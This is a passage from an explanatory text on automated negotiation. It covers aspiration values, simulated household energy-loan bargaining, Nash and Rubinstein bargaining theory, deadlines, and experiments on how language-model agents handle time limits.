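| Net demand of A (kWh) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Net demand of B (kWh) | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

A asks to borrow 0.5 kWh now and return it in hour 2. B refuses and offers to lend 1 kWh to be returned in hour 4, and A accepts. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that A's offer falls below B's aspiration value, which is plausible given how much energy each agent would have to trade with the outside market. Without a loan, and ignoring the batteries, A would have to trade 6 kWh and B 7 kWh. The loan A proposed would reduce A's total to 5 kWh but leave B's at 7 kWh, because B would get the energy back when it already has a surplus. The loan they agree on reduces A's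 total to 4 kWh and B's to 5 kWh.

### Agreement in round 1,560

In the simulations, households could choose among 15 quantities and a long list of return times, and each session lasted at most 5,000 rounds. The data on electricity use and solar generation were real, and the researchers added random noise to imitate imperfect forecasts.

In one session examined in detail, two households each had an aspiration quantile of 80%. One put a weight of 0.33 on battery losses and 0.67 on independence from the market, and the other did the reverse. In round 1,560 they agreed on a loan that was in the best fifth for both, much better than no exchange and very close to the Nash solution.

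The round in which the agents agreed can be used to check the set-up. If they took turns working down their lists, the successful offer was the 780th on one agent's list. Return times in quarter-hour steps over a day would give 1,425 possible loans, with only 285 in each household's best fifth, so both agents would have run out of new offers by round 570. The paper's formula for the return times, taken literally, gives 5,385 loans, with 1,077 in each region. That is enough for a 780th offer, but it means the domain was larger than the 24-hour horizon suggests.

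The agents may have missed the exact Nash solution because neither was looking for it. This is a simpler explanation than the one Chakraborty and colleagues give, which is the agents' individual preferences. A top-down agent proposes its favourite deals, and the first one the other agent finds acceptable becomes the agreement. In the ten-deal domain, this gives d when A opens, although f has the larger product of gains.

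The paper also doesn't make clear how the researchers located the Nash solution. They define it as the loan with the largest product of utilities, without subtracting the reservation values. The utilities in their published example are negative, so a worse loan can have a larger product. A loan worth −2 to both households would have a product of 4, compared with 1 for a loan worth −1 to both. The plotted solution looks sensible, so they presumably rescaled the utilities or used gains over the reservation values.

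### Nine households, then a hundred

In the next simulation, nine households could negotiate every 15 minutes for a week. At first, each household chose its partners at random. As it gained experience, it usually chose the partner with whom its past agreements had been closest to the Nash solution, but it occasionally still chose one at random.

The success rate was 85% with learning, compared with 80% when households always chose partners at random. This makes sense if some pairs have overlapping regions and others don't, because a household can then do better by changing partners without changing its aspiration value. But the paper gives only one figure for each method and doesn't report how much the results varied, so a difference of five percentage points is weak evidence that learning helps.

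In another test, the researchers made every pair of households negotiate over four days. They report that households 6, 7 and 8 "never settle for any contract" and should not negotiate at all. If these three never agreed with anyone, only 15 of the 36 possible pairs could succeed, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% success rate under random pairing. Perhaps they failed only with one another, which would affect three pairs. Or the success rate may be the share of quarter-hours in which at least one pair made a deal.

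Choosiness doesn't fully explain these households' failures either. The table of specifications lists 75%, 80% and 80% for them, but household 9 reached agreements at 85%. The column is headed "Reservation (%)", so these figures may not be aspiration quantiles. For the two-household case, the corresponding table lists 52% and 50%, while the session described above used 80% for both.

All nine households did better by negotiating than by managing their batteries alone. To measure fairness, the researchers multiplied together the nine households' improvements over not using their batteries. The paper's text gives this product as 2.79 × 10¹⁹ with negotiation and 2.21 × 10¹⁷ without it, but a figure caption gives 1.38 × 10¹⁹ and 3.35 × 10¹⁷. Negotiation therefore made the typical improvement per household about 1.7 times as large according to the text and 1.5 times according to the caption, so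 the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The loans also affected the grid outside the cooperative. A deal that is Pareto-optimal for the two agents making it can still have drawbacks for others. Average power through the shared connection fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36 kW, but the highest peak rose from 2.40 to 6.34 kW. The households had no reason to avoid peaks. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the highest peak was still within the connection's limit and that households could include a price for peaks in their utility functions.

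The last simulation had 100 households, and again all of them benefited. The additional households' electricity profiles were copies of the original ones with small changes. The test shows that the method can run with many households, but gives little evidence of how it would work in a neighbourhood where people's needs differ more.

### What honest simulated households leave open

Every household in these simulations ran the same program, judged loans by its true preferences and returned what it had borrowed. The program made each household offer and accept only loans within its own region, so every agreement had to lie where the two regions overlapped. The simulations can show how often such households find a deal and how much they gain, but they can't test whether real households would stay within their regions.

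It also doesn't show whether the households would want to keep the aspiration values they were given. A household might get better loans by becoming choosier, especially if its neighbours are easy to please. If many households did this, the success rate could fall. Testing this would have required letting households change their strategies in response to one another.

Households also choose partners by how close an agreement was to the Nash solution, but to measure this a household needs its partner's utilities as well as its own, and utilities are supposed to be private. A simulation can look up both, but real households would have to reveal their utilities or rely on estimates. A household asked to reveal its utilities could misstate them to look like a fairer partner than it was.

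## How high to set the aspiration value

The trade-off between better deals and more frequent ones is easiest to calculate when two agents divide a sum of 1 and each cares only about its own share. An agent's aspiration value is then the smallest share it will accept.

### One demand and an unknown minimum

Suppose A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share x. B accepts if the remaining 1 − x is at least B's minimum, and A thinks this minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance that B accepts is then 1 − x, so A gets x(1 − x) on average. The best demand is 1/2, which gives A 1/4 on average. Half of these negotiations fail, even though B would always have accepted some smaller demand.

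If A has a reservation value r, it still gets r when B refuses. Demanding x then gives A an average payoff of r + (x − r)(1 − x), and the best demand is (1 + r)/2, halfway between r and 1. With r = 0.25, A should demand 0.625 and expect B to refuse 62.5% of the time. In *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues give the example of a house seller who would take $250,000 and thinks the buyer's limit is between $200,000 and $300,000. With one offer to make, the seller should ask for $275,000.

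A better fallback also favours riskier proposals when only a few deals are possible. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) gives an example in which Bo can propose one restaurant to Ace before dinner time. If Ace refuses, Bo either gets nothing or eats a meal from the freezer, worth 0.2.

| Proposal | Utility to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Bo's average with no fallback | Bo's average with the freezer meal |
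|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Without a fallback, Bo should propose fast food. With the freezer meal as a fallback, Bo should propose sushi, although Ace will probably refuse. For longer negotiations, Florijn and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever proposal raises the average most, then sorts the chosen proposals from best to worst. If Bo has time for two proposals, sushi should come first either way, followed by Italian if Bo has the freezer meal and fast food if not. The fallback raises the lowest utility Bo should propose from 0.3 to 0.5.

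Repeated demands for a share of a pie are harder to plan, because each refusal reveals something about B's minimum. Baarslag and colleagues ignore this information and treat each demand's chance of acceptance as independent of earlier refusals. With r = 0, their agent demands 0.5 if it has one offer left, 0.625 with two and 0.695 with three. These match the cutoffs for accepting random offers in "When to accept an offer". Independence holds for random offers but not for repeated demands, because B's minimum stays the same from one demand to the next.

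The agent therefore expects too much, as the paper acknowledges. With 100 offers, it expects 0.96 on average, but even an agent that knew B's minimum would average only 0.5. With two offers, it demands 0.625 and then 0.5, and expects 0.39 but averages about 0.30. An agent that learned from the first refusal would demand 2/3 and then 1/3, and average 0.33. Even so, Baarslag and colleagues report that their agent outperformed the other strategies they tested, including the top three agents of 2012. Some of those opponents lowered their minimums over time, which may have made holding out less harmful than it is against a fixed minimum.

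### When both sides choose

So far B's minimum has been random, but B can choose it as carefully as A chooses its demand. In 1953 Nash described a game in which both players name their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than 1, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

Every exact split is an equilibrium of this game. If B demands 0.3, A's best reply is to demand 0.7, and B's best reply to 0.7 is 0.3. The same argument works for 0.5 and 0.5, or for 0.99 and 0.01. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand everything and get nothing, since neither can gain by asking for less.

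The ten-deal domain has the same problem. Suppose the agents choose fixed aspiration values and always find a deal if their regions overlap. If A chooses 75 and B chooses 60, only d is in the overlap, and neither agent can gain by changing its value alone. The same is true if A chooses 60 and B chooses 80, which leads to f, and for the values that single out b, g or i. All five deals that are Pareto-optimal and beat both reservation values can therefore be equilibrium outcomes.

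Nash narrowed the choice by making the players slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Suppose A demands 0.8 and B demands 0.2. If either asks for 0.01 more, the risk that the demands add up to more than there is to divide rises by the same small amount. But A risks losing 0.8 and B only 0.2, so B has more reason to raise its demand and A has more reason to lower its own. These incentives balance at 0.5 each, where both have the same amount to lose. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give the general proof that equilibria with some chance of agreement approach the Nash solution as the uncertainty shrinks. Rasmusen similarly reaches an equal split in a model where players choose how tough to be and toughness raises the risk of breakdown.

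### Stubborn agents and adaptive ones

If A will accept nothing below 0.9 and B knows this, B's best reply is to settle for 0.1. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, calls agents like A obstinate, because their demands don't depend on the opponent, and agents like B sophisticated, because they adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. The table shows what three such agents would earn, assuming that two sophisticated agents split equally.

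| Agent | Against one that insists on 0.5 | Against one that insists on 0.9 | Against an adaptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insists on 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Adaptive | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Among adaptive agents, a greedy newcomer that insists on 0.9 earns 0.9, while the others earn 0.5 from each other. If agents tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, the greedy strategy spreads until 80% of them use it. Both kinds of agent then average only 0.18, and 64% of meetings are between two greedy agents, who get nothing. The greedy strategy can't spread this way among agents that insist on half, because it earns nothing against them.

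Ellingsen's model allows many more strategies than these three. He found that when the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split. In an earlier version (Ellingsen, 1995), the winning strategy accepts any share of at least half and rejects anything smaller, which amounts to an aspiration value of 0.5. When the environment is noisy enough, more flexible agents survive too. Their flexibility attracts greedy opponents, so some negotiations fail.

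Stubbornness helps an agent only if the other agent knows about it. An aspiration value is private, and B can't tell from A's offers whether a minimum of 0.9 is real or a bluff. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the doubts of the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that real bargainers find it very hard to commit to a final offer. A designer can fix a number in a program more firmly than a person can keep a resolution, but the opponent would need to inspect the program to be sure. Sanktjohanser (2020), in *Optimally Stubborn*, studies a game in which stubborn players choose a demand at the start and never accept less, while rational players can change theirs. There is no equilibrium in which the two types always make different demands, so a demand alone doesn't fully reveal a player's type.

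### What turn-taking and impatience add

A threat to hold out is more believable if carrying it out would be in the agent's interest. We can work out which threats meet this test if the agents take turns and delay reduces the value of what they get. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 a round later. (Earlier, δ measured the loss over the whole negotiation.) With δ = 0.8, each round of delay reduces the value of whatever an agent eventually gets by a fifth.

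Suppose both agents know δ and the number of rounds left, and get nothing if they fail to agree. In the last round, the proposer can ask for everything, because the responder would get nothing by refusing and we assume that an agent accepts when it is indifferent. With two rounds left, the responder knows that it can refuse and take the whole pie next round, which is worth 0.8 today. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.8 and keeps 0.2. With three rounds left, the responder would get 0.2 in the next round by refusing, which is worth 0.16 today, so the proposer offers 0.16 and keeps 0.84.

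If x(n) is the proposer's share with n rounds left, then

x(1) = 1 and x(n) = 1 − δ·x(n − 1)

| Rounds left | Proposer's share | Smallest share the responder accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.738 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| 20 | 0.549 | 0.451 |
| No limit | 0.556 | 0.444 |

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, write the same result as the sum 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ and so on, with one term per round. The split depends almost entirely on who would make the last offer in a short negotiation, but that advantage fades in a long one, and the opener keeps slightly more than half. The agents always agree in the first round because both can foresee what would happen if they didn't.

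Rubinstein proved that the answer is unique even without a deadline, when there is no last round to reason back from. Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any equilibrium in which all threats are believable, and m the least. A responder can refuse and become the proposer, which is worth at least δm today, so M ≤ 1 − δm. A responder also accepts anything above δM, since it can't get more by waiting, so m ≥ 1 − δM. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ < 1, M and m must be equal. The proposer's share x then satisfies x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ), or 0.556 for δ = 0.8.

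In this equilibrium, the responder accepts any share at or above a threshold of 0.8 × 0.556 = 0.444, and demands 0.556 when its own turn comes. A threshold of 0.5 would not be believable. If A offered 0.45, B could refuse and insist on 0.5 in the next round, but that would be worth only 0.40 today.

In terms of aspiration regions, both agents have an aspiration value of 0.444, so their regions overlap where each gets between 0.444 and 0.556 of the pie. The proposer knows where the other agent's region begins, so it immediately proposes the split in the overlap that is best for itself, without the search that top-down agents need.

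Patience raises an agent's share. If A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, A gets 0.714 of the pie when it opens and 0.643 when B does. The shares also depend on the form of the loss from delay. Rubinstein considered players who lose a fixed amount each round. If A loses 0.01 per round and B loses 0.02, and A opens, A gets the entire pie. If the losses are swapped, A gets only 0.01. A small difference in losses can therefore decide who gets all or nearly all of the pie, which is a reason not to trust the model's exact numbers when nobody has measured how much each agent loses by waiting.

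### When the pie comes in pieces

Rubinstein's theorem holds only if the players can divide the pie as finely as they like. As Binmore and colleagues point out, if two players divide a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division can again be an equilibrium. A player then loses more by giving up one more cent than by waiting another round.

The gaps between the ten deals are much larger, so less patience is enough to cause the problem. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of an agent's gain over its reservation value by 5%. If both expect to agree on i, B will refuse g, because g offers a gain of 60, while a gain of 65 next round is worth 61.75 today. A can't get more, so it settles for i and gains 5. But if both expect to agree on b, A can hold out in the same way, and B settles for a gain of 10. The agents can also settle on d, f or g if both expect that deal. The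 theory therefore leaves the same five deals possible as the demand game, unless a deadline gives the agents a last round to reason back from.

Binmore and colleagues think that real bargainers usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in patience, in which case the theorem would still hold. The opposite seems more likely for software agents that exchange thousands of offers over a limited list of deals.

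### Back to the Nash solution

When the pie is finely divisible, turn-taking has a unique equilibrium that approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed this for two kinds of pressure, impatience and a risk that the negotiation breaks down after a refusal.

Suppose A's proposal would give the agents gains of a₁ and b₁, and B's proposal would give them a₂ and b₂. Each proposal gives the responder just as much as waiting to make the next proposal would, so b₁ = δb₂ and a₂ = δa₁. Then a₁b₁ = δa₁b₂ = a₂b₂, so the two proposals have the same product of gains. With δ = 0.8, that product is 0.556 × 0.444, or about 0.247. As δ approaches 1, the proposals converge, from opposite sides, on the point where the product is largest. For a pie of size 1 and no reservation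 values, that point is the equal split, with a product of 0.25.

How much a reservation value helps depends on how the negotiation can fail. Suppose A has an alternative worth 0.3, B has none, and the agents lose almost nothing by waiting. If an accident could end the negotiation after any refusal and force A to take the alternative, A's share is 0.65, the number that maximises (x − 0.3)(1 − x). If the negotiation ends only when an agent chooses to leave, A gets 0.5. It would never leave for 0.3 when it can get 0.5 by staying, so threatening to leave has no effect. If the alternative were worth 0.6, B would have to match it.

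The share of 0.65 is also the best single demand for an agent with r = 0.3 that knows nothing about B's minimum. The two problems maximise the same expression, but 1 − x is B's gain in one and the chance that B accepts in the other. A gets 0.65 every time if both agents know the whole situation and reason perfectly, but only 35% of the time if it has to guess B's minimum.

### Several issues at once

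Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings extended the backward reasoning to negotiations over several issues with a deadline. They treated each issue as a separate pie to divide and compared three procedures: negotiating all the issues as one package, negotiating them at the same time but separately, and settling them one after another.

The package is better because the agents can trade one issue against another. Suppose the job hunter and the employer have the same weights as before (0.7 on office days for the job hunter, 0.7 on salary for the employer) and can split each issue in any proportion. Two rounds are left, δ is 0.8, and the job hunter proposes. If the employer refuses, it can take all of both issues in the next round, which is worth 0.8 to it today.

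If the issues are negotiated separately, the job hunter has to give up 0.8 of each pie, leaving it a utility of 0.2. In a package, it can give the employer the whole salary pie, worth 0.7 to the employer, and a third of the office-days pie, worth another 0.1. The employer gets 0.8 either way, but in the package the job hunter keeps two thirds of the office-days pie, which it cares about most, for a utility of 0.467.

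Fatima and colleagues found the package to be the best procedure for each agent in all five settings they studied, and the only one that always led to a Pareto-optimal deal. Some settings had issues that depend on each other, and in some the agents were uncertain about each other's utilities. With full information, the agents agree on the whole package in the first round, and calculating the offers takes time proportional to the number of issues times the number of rounds. With uncertainty, the calculations take longer and the agreement may come later.

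The package also fits the definition of an aspiration region. An agent that applies one aspiration value to complete deals can make such trades, some of which an agent with a separate minimum for every issue would reject. In the example, the job hunter gives up its entire claim on salary.

### How much of this an agent can use

To calculate its equilibrium share, an agent needs to know the opponent's utilities and patience, and has to trust the opponent to reason in the same way. Baarslag and colleagues studied the best reply to particular kinds of opponents partly because equilibrium strategies assume full rationality on both sides. Even agents that learn from experience may not reach the split that backward reasoning predicts. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied learning in the ultimatum game, which is the one-round case in the table. A responder who refuses a tiny offer loses very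 little, so it has little reason to learn to accept, while the proposer loses almost the whole pie. In their model, the agents readily settle on splits that give the responder more than the theory predicts.

Experiments with people often go against the theory too, but *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* describes an exception. Under the protocol in that paper, neither party may offer a deal twice, and the last deal left becomes the agreement. With ten deals and A opening, A can refuse four offers and B can refuse five. A can therefore avoid its four worst deals and B its five worst, which leaves only f. If B opens, the same count leaves only d. (This ignores the option of leaving, since the paper assumes that both parties prefer any deal to none.)

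*Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* reports a study with 150 people, who tended to reach the equilibrium deals even though they often departed from the equilibrium strategy. A program that followed the strategy did significantly better than the human negotiators. Both rankings were known in the study, so the result doesn't show that the theory works for agents with private utilities. But the counting argument also gives each party a safe aspiration value that depends only on its own ranking. When A opens, it can insist on one of its six best deals, whatever B prefers.

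Researchers still use Rubinstein's equilibrium as a benchmark. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), for example, uses it to measure the efficiency of agents built on language models. Designers can also use it to identify aspiration values that an opponent could exploit. With δ = 0.8 and no deadline, an agent that accepts 0.3 gives up 0.144 unnecessarily, because a rational opponent would rather offer 0.444 than wait. An agent that insists on 0.6 can get more than 0.444 from an opponent that knows this and adapts, but it will never agree with a copy of itself.

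An agent that doesn't know δ can't calculate the 0.444 threshold. Its designer can still test for the weakness by running the agent against an opponent that offers slightly less in each new negotiation and recording how far the accepted share falls. MiCRO, which Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues found to be in equilibrium with itself, limits such losses without a calculated threshold because it stops conceding when its opponent does.

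## What a deadline changes

The backward reasoning in the previous section starts from a last round that both agents know in advance. Most negotiating programs don't reason this way, and many don't know how many turns they will get. A deadline can still end their negotiation before they reach a deal that both would accept.

Some deadlines limit the number of rounds and others limit the clock time. A shared deadline, such as the competition's three minutes, ends the negotiation for both agents at a moment they know in advance. A private deadline binds only one agent. For example, a buyer's agent may have to find a supplier by noon without the seller's agent knowing.

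### Running out of rounds

Suppose A's aspiration value is again 60 and B's is 55, so both would accept d, e or f. If A opens and both agents work down their lists, the offers in the first six rounds are a, j, b, i, c and g, none of which is in the overlap. With a limit of six rounds, the negotiation ends there and each agent gets 25, although any of the three shared deals would have given both at least 55.

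Adding a seventh round wouldn't be enough for the agents to reach an agreement. A would propose d in that round, but B would need an eighth to accept it. Lowering A's aspiration value to 45 wouldn't produce an agreement within six rounds either. It would add g to the overlap, but B doesn't propose g until round 6, so A would have no turn left to accept it.

An agent that knows the deadline can skip some deals. A makes three offers that B has time to answer, in rounds 1, 3 and 5. If A aims for 100, then 80, then 60, it proposes a, c and f. B accepts f in round 6, so A gets 60 instead of 25.

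### Seconds instead of turns

Under a clock limit, the number of rounds that fit depends on how fast the agents respond. The two top-down agents need eight turns, four each. If A takes 10 seconds per turn and B takes 30, they finish in 160 seconds, inside a three-minute limit. If B takes 40 seconds, they would need 200 seconds, so time runs out and A loses the deal even though it answered quickly.

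With a deadline, an agent that spends longer analysing its opponent may make better offers but fewer of them. Slow messages also reduce the number of offers, and both agents may be unable to predict the delays.

Delays also mean an agent should finish conceding slightly before the end. Suppose a Boulware agent A has an aspiration value that falls from 100 to 40 over 180 seconds, with γ = 1/5. Deal g, worth 45 to A, enters A's aspiration region after about 177 seconds. If an offer and its reply take five seconds, A must send its last offer by second 175, when its aspiration value is still 48. A therefore can't propose g in time, even though it was prepared to settle for it. Setting T to 175 in the formula solves the problem, provided the delay is no longer than five seconds.

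A deadline also gives an agent a reason to make its last offer as late as possible. If B has time to accept but not to make a counteroffer, it has to choose between A's offer and no agreement. Under alternating offers, A can force this choice by delaying its offer. But if A misjudges the delay by a second or two, both agents end up with their reservation values.

### Planning the last few offers

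When only a few offers remain, an agent can plan them together. It needs an estimate of the chance that the other agent would accept each deal. Suppose the agent proposes deals with utilities u₁, u₂, …, u_D in that order, the chances of acceptance are a₁, a₂, …, a_D, and the agent gets r if the other agent refuses them all. Florijn and colleagues calculate the average result as

a₁u₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂u₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃u₃ + … + r·(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_D)

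Each proposal counts only if the other agent has refused all the earlier ones.

Checking every possible sequence quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 deals and five offers give 10¹⁵ sequences. MIA-RVelous, Florijn and colleagues' algorithm from the previous section, avoids this by adding one proposal at a time and sorting the plan from best to worst. According to their theorem, the resulting plan is the best possible, and finding it takes time proportional to n²D for n deals and D offers.

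The agent should sort its proposals from most to least preferred. Swapping two neighbouring proposals changes the outcome only if the other agent would accept either of them. In that case, whichever is proposed first becomes the agreement, so the agent should start with the one it prefers.

For Bo and Ace's choice of restaurant in the previous section, the formula gives these plans:

| Proposals Bo can make | Best plan with no fallback | Average | Best plan with a freezer meal worth 0.2 | Average |
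|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast food | 0.27 | sushi | 0.34 |
| 2 | sushi, fast food | 0.40 | sushi, Italian | 0.44 |
| 3 | sushi, Italian, fast food | 0.47 | sushi, Italian, fast food | 0.48 |

Each extra turn adds a restaurant to the plan without removing any. The freezer meal matters less as the number of turns grows. With three proposals, Ace refuses all three less than 5% of the time, so the freezer meal adds only about 0.01 to Bo's average.

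The same method can rescue the six-round negotiation. Suppose A thinks B has a 5% chance of accepting a, 20% for each of b and c, 50% for each of d and e, and 80% for f. With one offer left, A should propose f. With two left, it should propose d, then f. With three left, it should propose b, d and f in that order, for an expected payoff of about 69. If A follows this plan, B refuses b but accepts d in round 4, and A gets 75.

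If A instead thought that B was equally likely to accept any deal in its region, the best plan would be to go down the list from the top, offering a, b and c, the three offers that failed before. This is a poor assumption when the agents' interests conflict.

As with the repeated demands in the previous section, the algorithm does not account for what A can learn about B from each refusal, so A's expected average of 69 is too high. The plan also covers only A's own offers, so A still needs a rule for when to accept B's.

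### When each side hides its deadline

Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each has a firm deadline that only it knows. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed this case for agents that can make and accept offers at any moment, without taking turns. Each agent knows how likely the other's deadline is to fall at any given time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the first deadline arrives, and the agent whose deadline it is concedes the entire pie.

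An example shows why the agents don't split the pie sooner. Suppose each deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next hour, and A considers offering an even split at the start. If A's deadline were at minute 50, it would outlast its opponent five times out of six, so it would rather wait than take half. A would want to make the offer only if its deadline fell in the first 30 minutes.

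B can work this out. If its own deadline is later than minute 15, B has a better than even chance of outlasting such an agent, so it refuses. A can then work out that only opponents with deadlines in the first 15 minutes would accept, so it should wait for them to give in unless its own deadline is before minute 7.5. Each further step of the argument halves the time, until nobody should offer or accept an even split. The same argument rules out other splits.

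Sandholm and Vulkan found that, in most cases, impatience does not break the deadlock, and neither an agent's discount factor nor its attitude to risk affects what it gets. This is partly because an agent that concedes everything now gets nothing, while waiting gives it some chance of the whole pie, and even a heavily discounted pie is better than none. Offering a split doesn't help either, because the other agent can infer that the deadline is probably close and then expects only a short wait for the rest of the pie.

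In the model of Fatima and colleagues, agents with a shared deadline and full information agree in the first round, so a deadline alone need not make rational agents wait. Whether the agents know each other's deadlines also matters, and an agent with an early deadline has good reason to hide it.

The theory relies on strong assumptions about the agents. In the ten-deal domain, conceding everything would mean A accepting i, for a gain of 5, or B accepting b, for a gain of 10. An agent with a fixed aspiration value well above its reservation value would refuse such a deal even as its time ran out. Agents that follow simple concession curves don't infer anything from the timing of an offer, so they can agree on a split long before the first deadline.

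### Deals at the last moment

People often settle just before a deadline. In a sample of court cases that Williams described in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day itself. Court cases are hard to interpret, though, because the parties may also learn more about the evidence as the trial approaches.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published the best-known ones in 1988. Pairs of people bargained anonymously by computer over how to share lottery tickets, with a fixed time limit. Agreements clustered near the deadline, and changes in the set-up affected this pattern far less than they affected other aspects of the outcome.

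Both sides in these experiments knew when time would run out, so deals can come late even when nobody is hiding a deadline. Each side may have hoped to make the last offer. Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, gives another explanation, which is that if some bargainers are truly obstinate, rational ones can gain by imitating them. When nobody knows exactly when the deadline will arrive, the imitators hold out and risk losing the deal, and many agreements come shortly before the end.

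*What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) studies a negotiation in which the responder has lost track of the time but the proposer hasn't. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps making the offer she likes best until the final period, when she considers giving way to save the deal. The responder's confusion helps him because, if he knew it was the last period, he would have to accept her favourite offer or get nothing. Since he doesn't know, he can reasonably refuse and hope for a better one.

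Tighter deadlines can also cause more negotiations to fail. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports experiments in which opening proposals and concessions were similar whatever the time pressure, but there were more disagreements and fewer equal splits when time was short. Last-moment deals made up a larger share of agreements under pressure, but this difference disappeared when failed negotiations were counted too. The evidence that time pressure makes people settle late is therefore weaker than the evidence that it stops some of them from settling.

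When software agents negotiate, the timing of a deal depends on how they are programmed. Two Boulware agents tend to agree late because their aspiration values hardly change until the deadline is near. MiCRO agents respond to offers instead of the clock, so they can finish much earlier. Late deals between programs can therefore result from the concession formula, without any strategic waiting.

### Language models and the clock

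A conventional agent can read a timer and put the result into its formula. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer the time from the conversation or look it up.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a job contract in four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. The agents had no clock of their own. Some learned only the total time at the start, while others also saw the seconds left at every turn.

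With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, the pairs reached agreement in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and in 97 of 300 with it. The offers were about equally good in both groups, but the agents were more willing to accept them with the countdown. For an offer of the same value and the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high.

With a limit of five turns, 99% of pairs using the same model reached a deal. The pairs that often failed without a countdown had exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they had enough turns to reach a deal but didn't do so in time.

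A vague warning at every turn that the deadline was approaching worked even better than the countdown. The agents saw this warning from the start, so they could not learn from it how much time was left. Part of their difficulty therefore seems to be acting on a deadline, even when they know how much time remains.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues also instructed the agents to estimate, before each move, how much time had passed and how much remained. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in agreement.

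| Condition | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time only | 1.7% | 43.3% | 16.3% |
| Told to track time | 35.7% | 55.7% | 14.3% |
| Countdown | 23.7% | 70.3% | 35.3% |

The instruction helped two models but not GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed the simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini agreed in at least 95% of negotiations without the instruction, but in only 21% to 60% with it, depending on the time limit.

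Some models also reasoned too slowly to exchange enough offers before time ran out, like agent B in the earlier example. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and got through only about 2.5 messages per negotiation, so it rarely reached a deal even with a countdown. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with reasoning off and in at most 3% with it on.

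Newer models can be much better at keeping time, but they differ widely. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on coding, research and other tasks for a set period, with a clock available. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. These weren't negotiations, and the agents had been told to use the full time, so they lost nothing by running slightly over. In a negotiation, an acceptance that arrives 6% late is worthless, and Astra overran by more than 5% in about a third of its runs.

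The agents also relied heavily on timestamps and other visible time cues. When asked how long a finished run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. After Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these cues from the record, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Astra's and Fable's rose to about 2.6.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated the duration of their own tasks by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for work that took seconds. A negotiator with this bias should concede too early, because it would underestimate how many offers it had time to make. The agents in the job-contract experiment held out too long, so poor forecasting alone probably doesn't explain their missed deadlines.

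Telling agents whether a deal loses value with delay can also change how quickly they agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained in a supply chain, either with a stated discount factor of 0.9 per round or with no discounting. They took longer to agree without discounting, but the deals were about as efficient. With a tight deadline, the extra rounds could have prevented an agreement.

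## When no agreement is reached

When a negotiation fails, both agents receive their reservation values, whatever the cause. A designer who wants fewer failures needs to know the cause, because the remedies differ. The table lists four causes, with examples from the ten-deal domain.

| Cause | Example | What would have led to a deal |
|---|---|---|
| No deal beats both reservation values | Each agent can get 70 elsewhere | Nothing, and both are right to leave |
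| Such deals exist, but the regions don't overlap | A holds out for 75 and B for 80 | A lower aspiration value for either agent |
| The regions overlap, but time runs out | A at 60 and B at 55, with only six rounds | More rounds, or skipping some deals |
| One agent walks away | A at 60 and B at 55, but A leaves in round 7 | Proposing d instead of leaving |

When A's aspiration value is 75 and B's is 80, A's region is {a, b, c, d} and B's is {f, g, i, j}. The regions have no deal in common, although eight deals, b to i, would give both agents more than their reservation value of 25. Both agents end up with 25, whereas f would have given A 60 and B 80.

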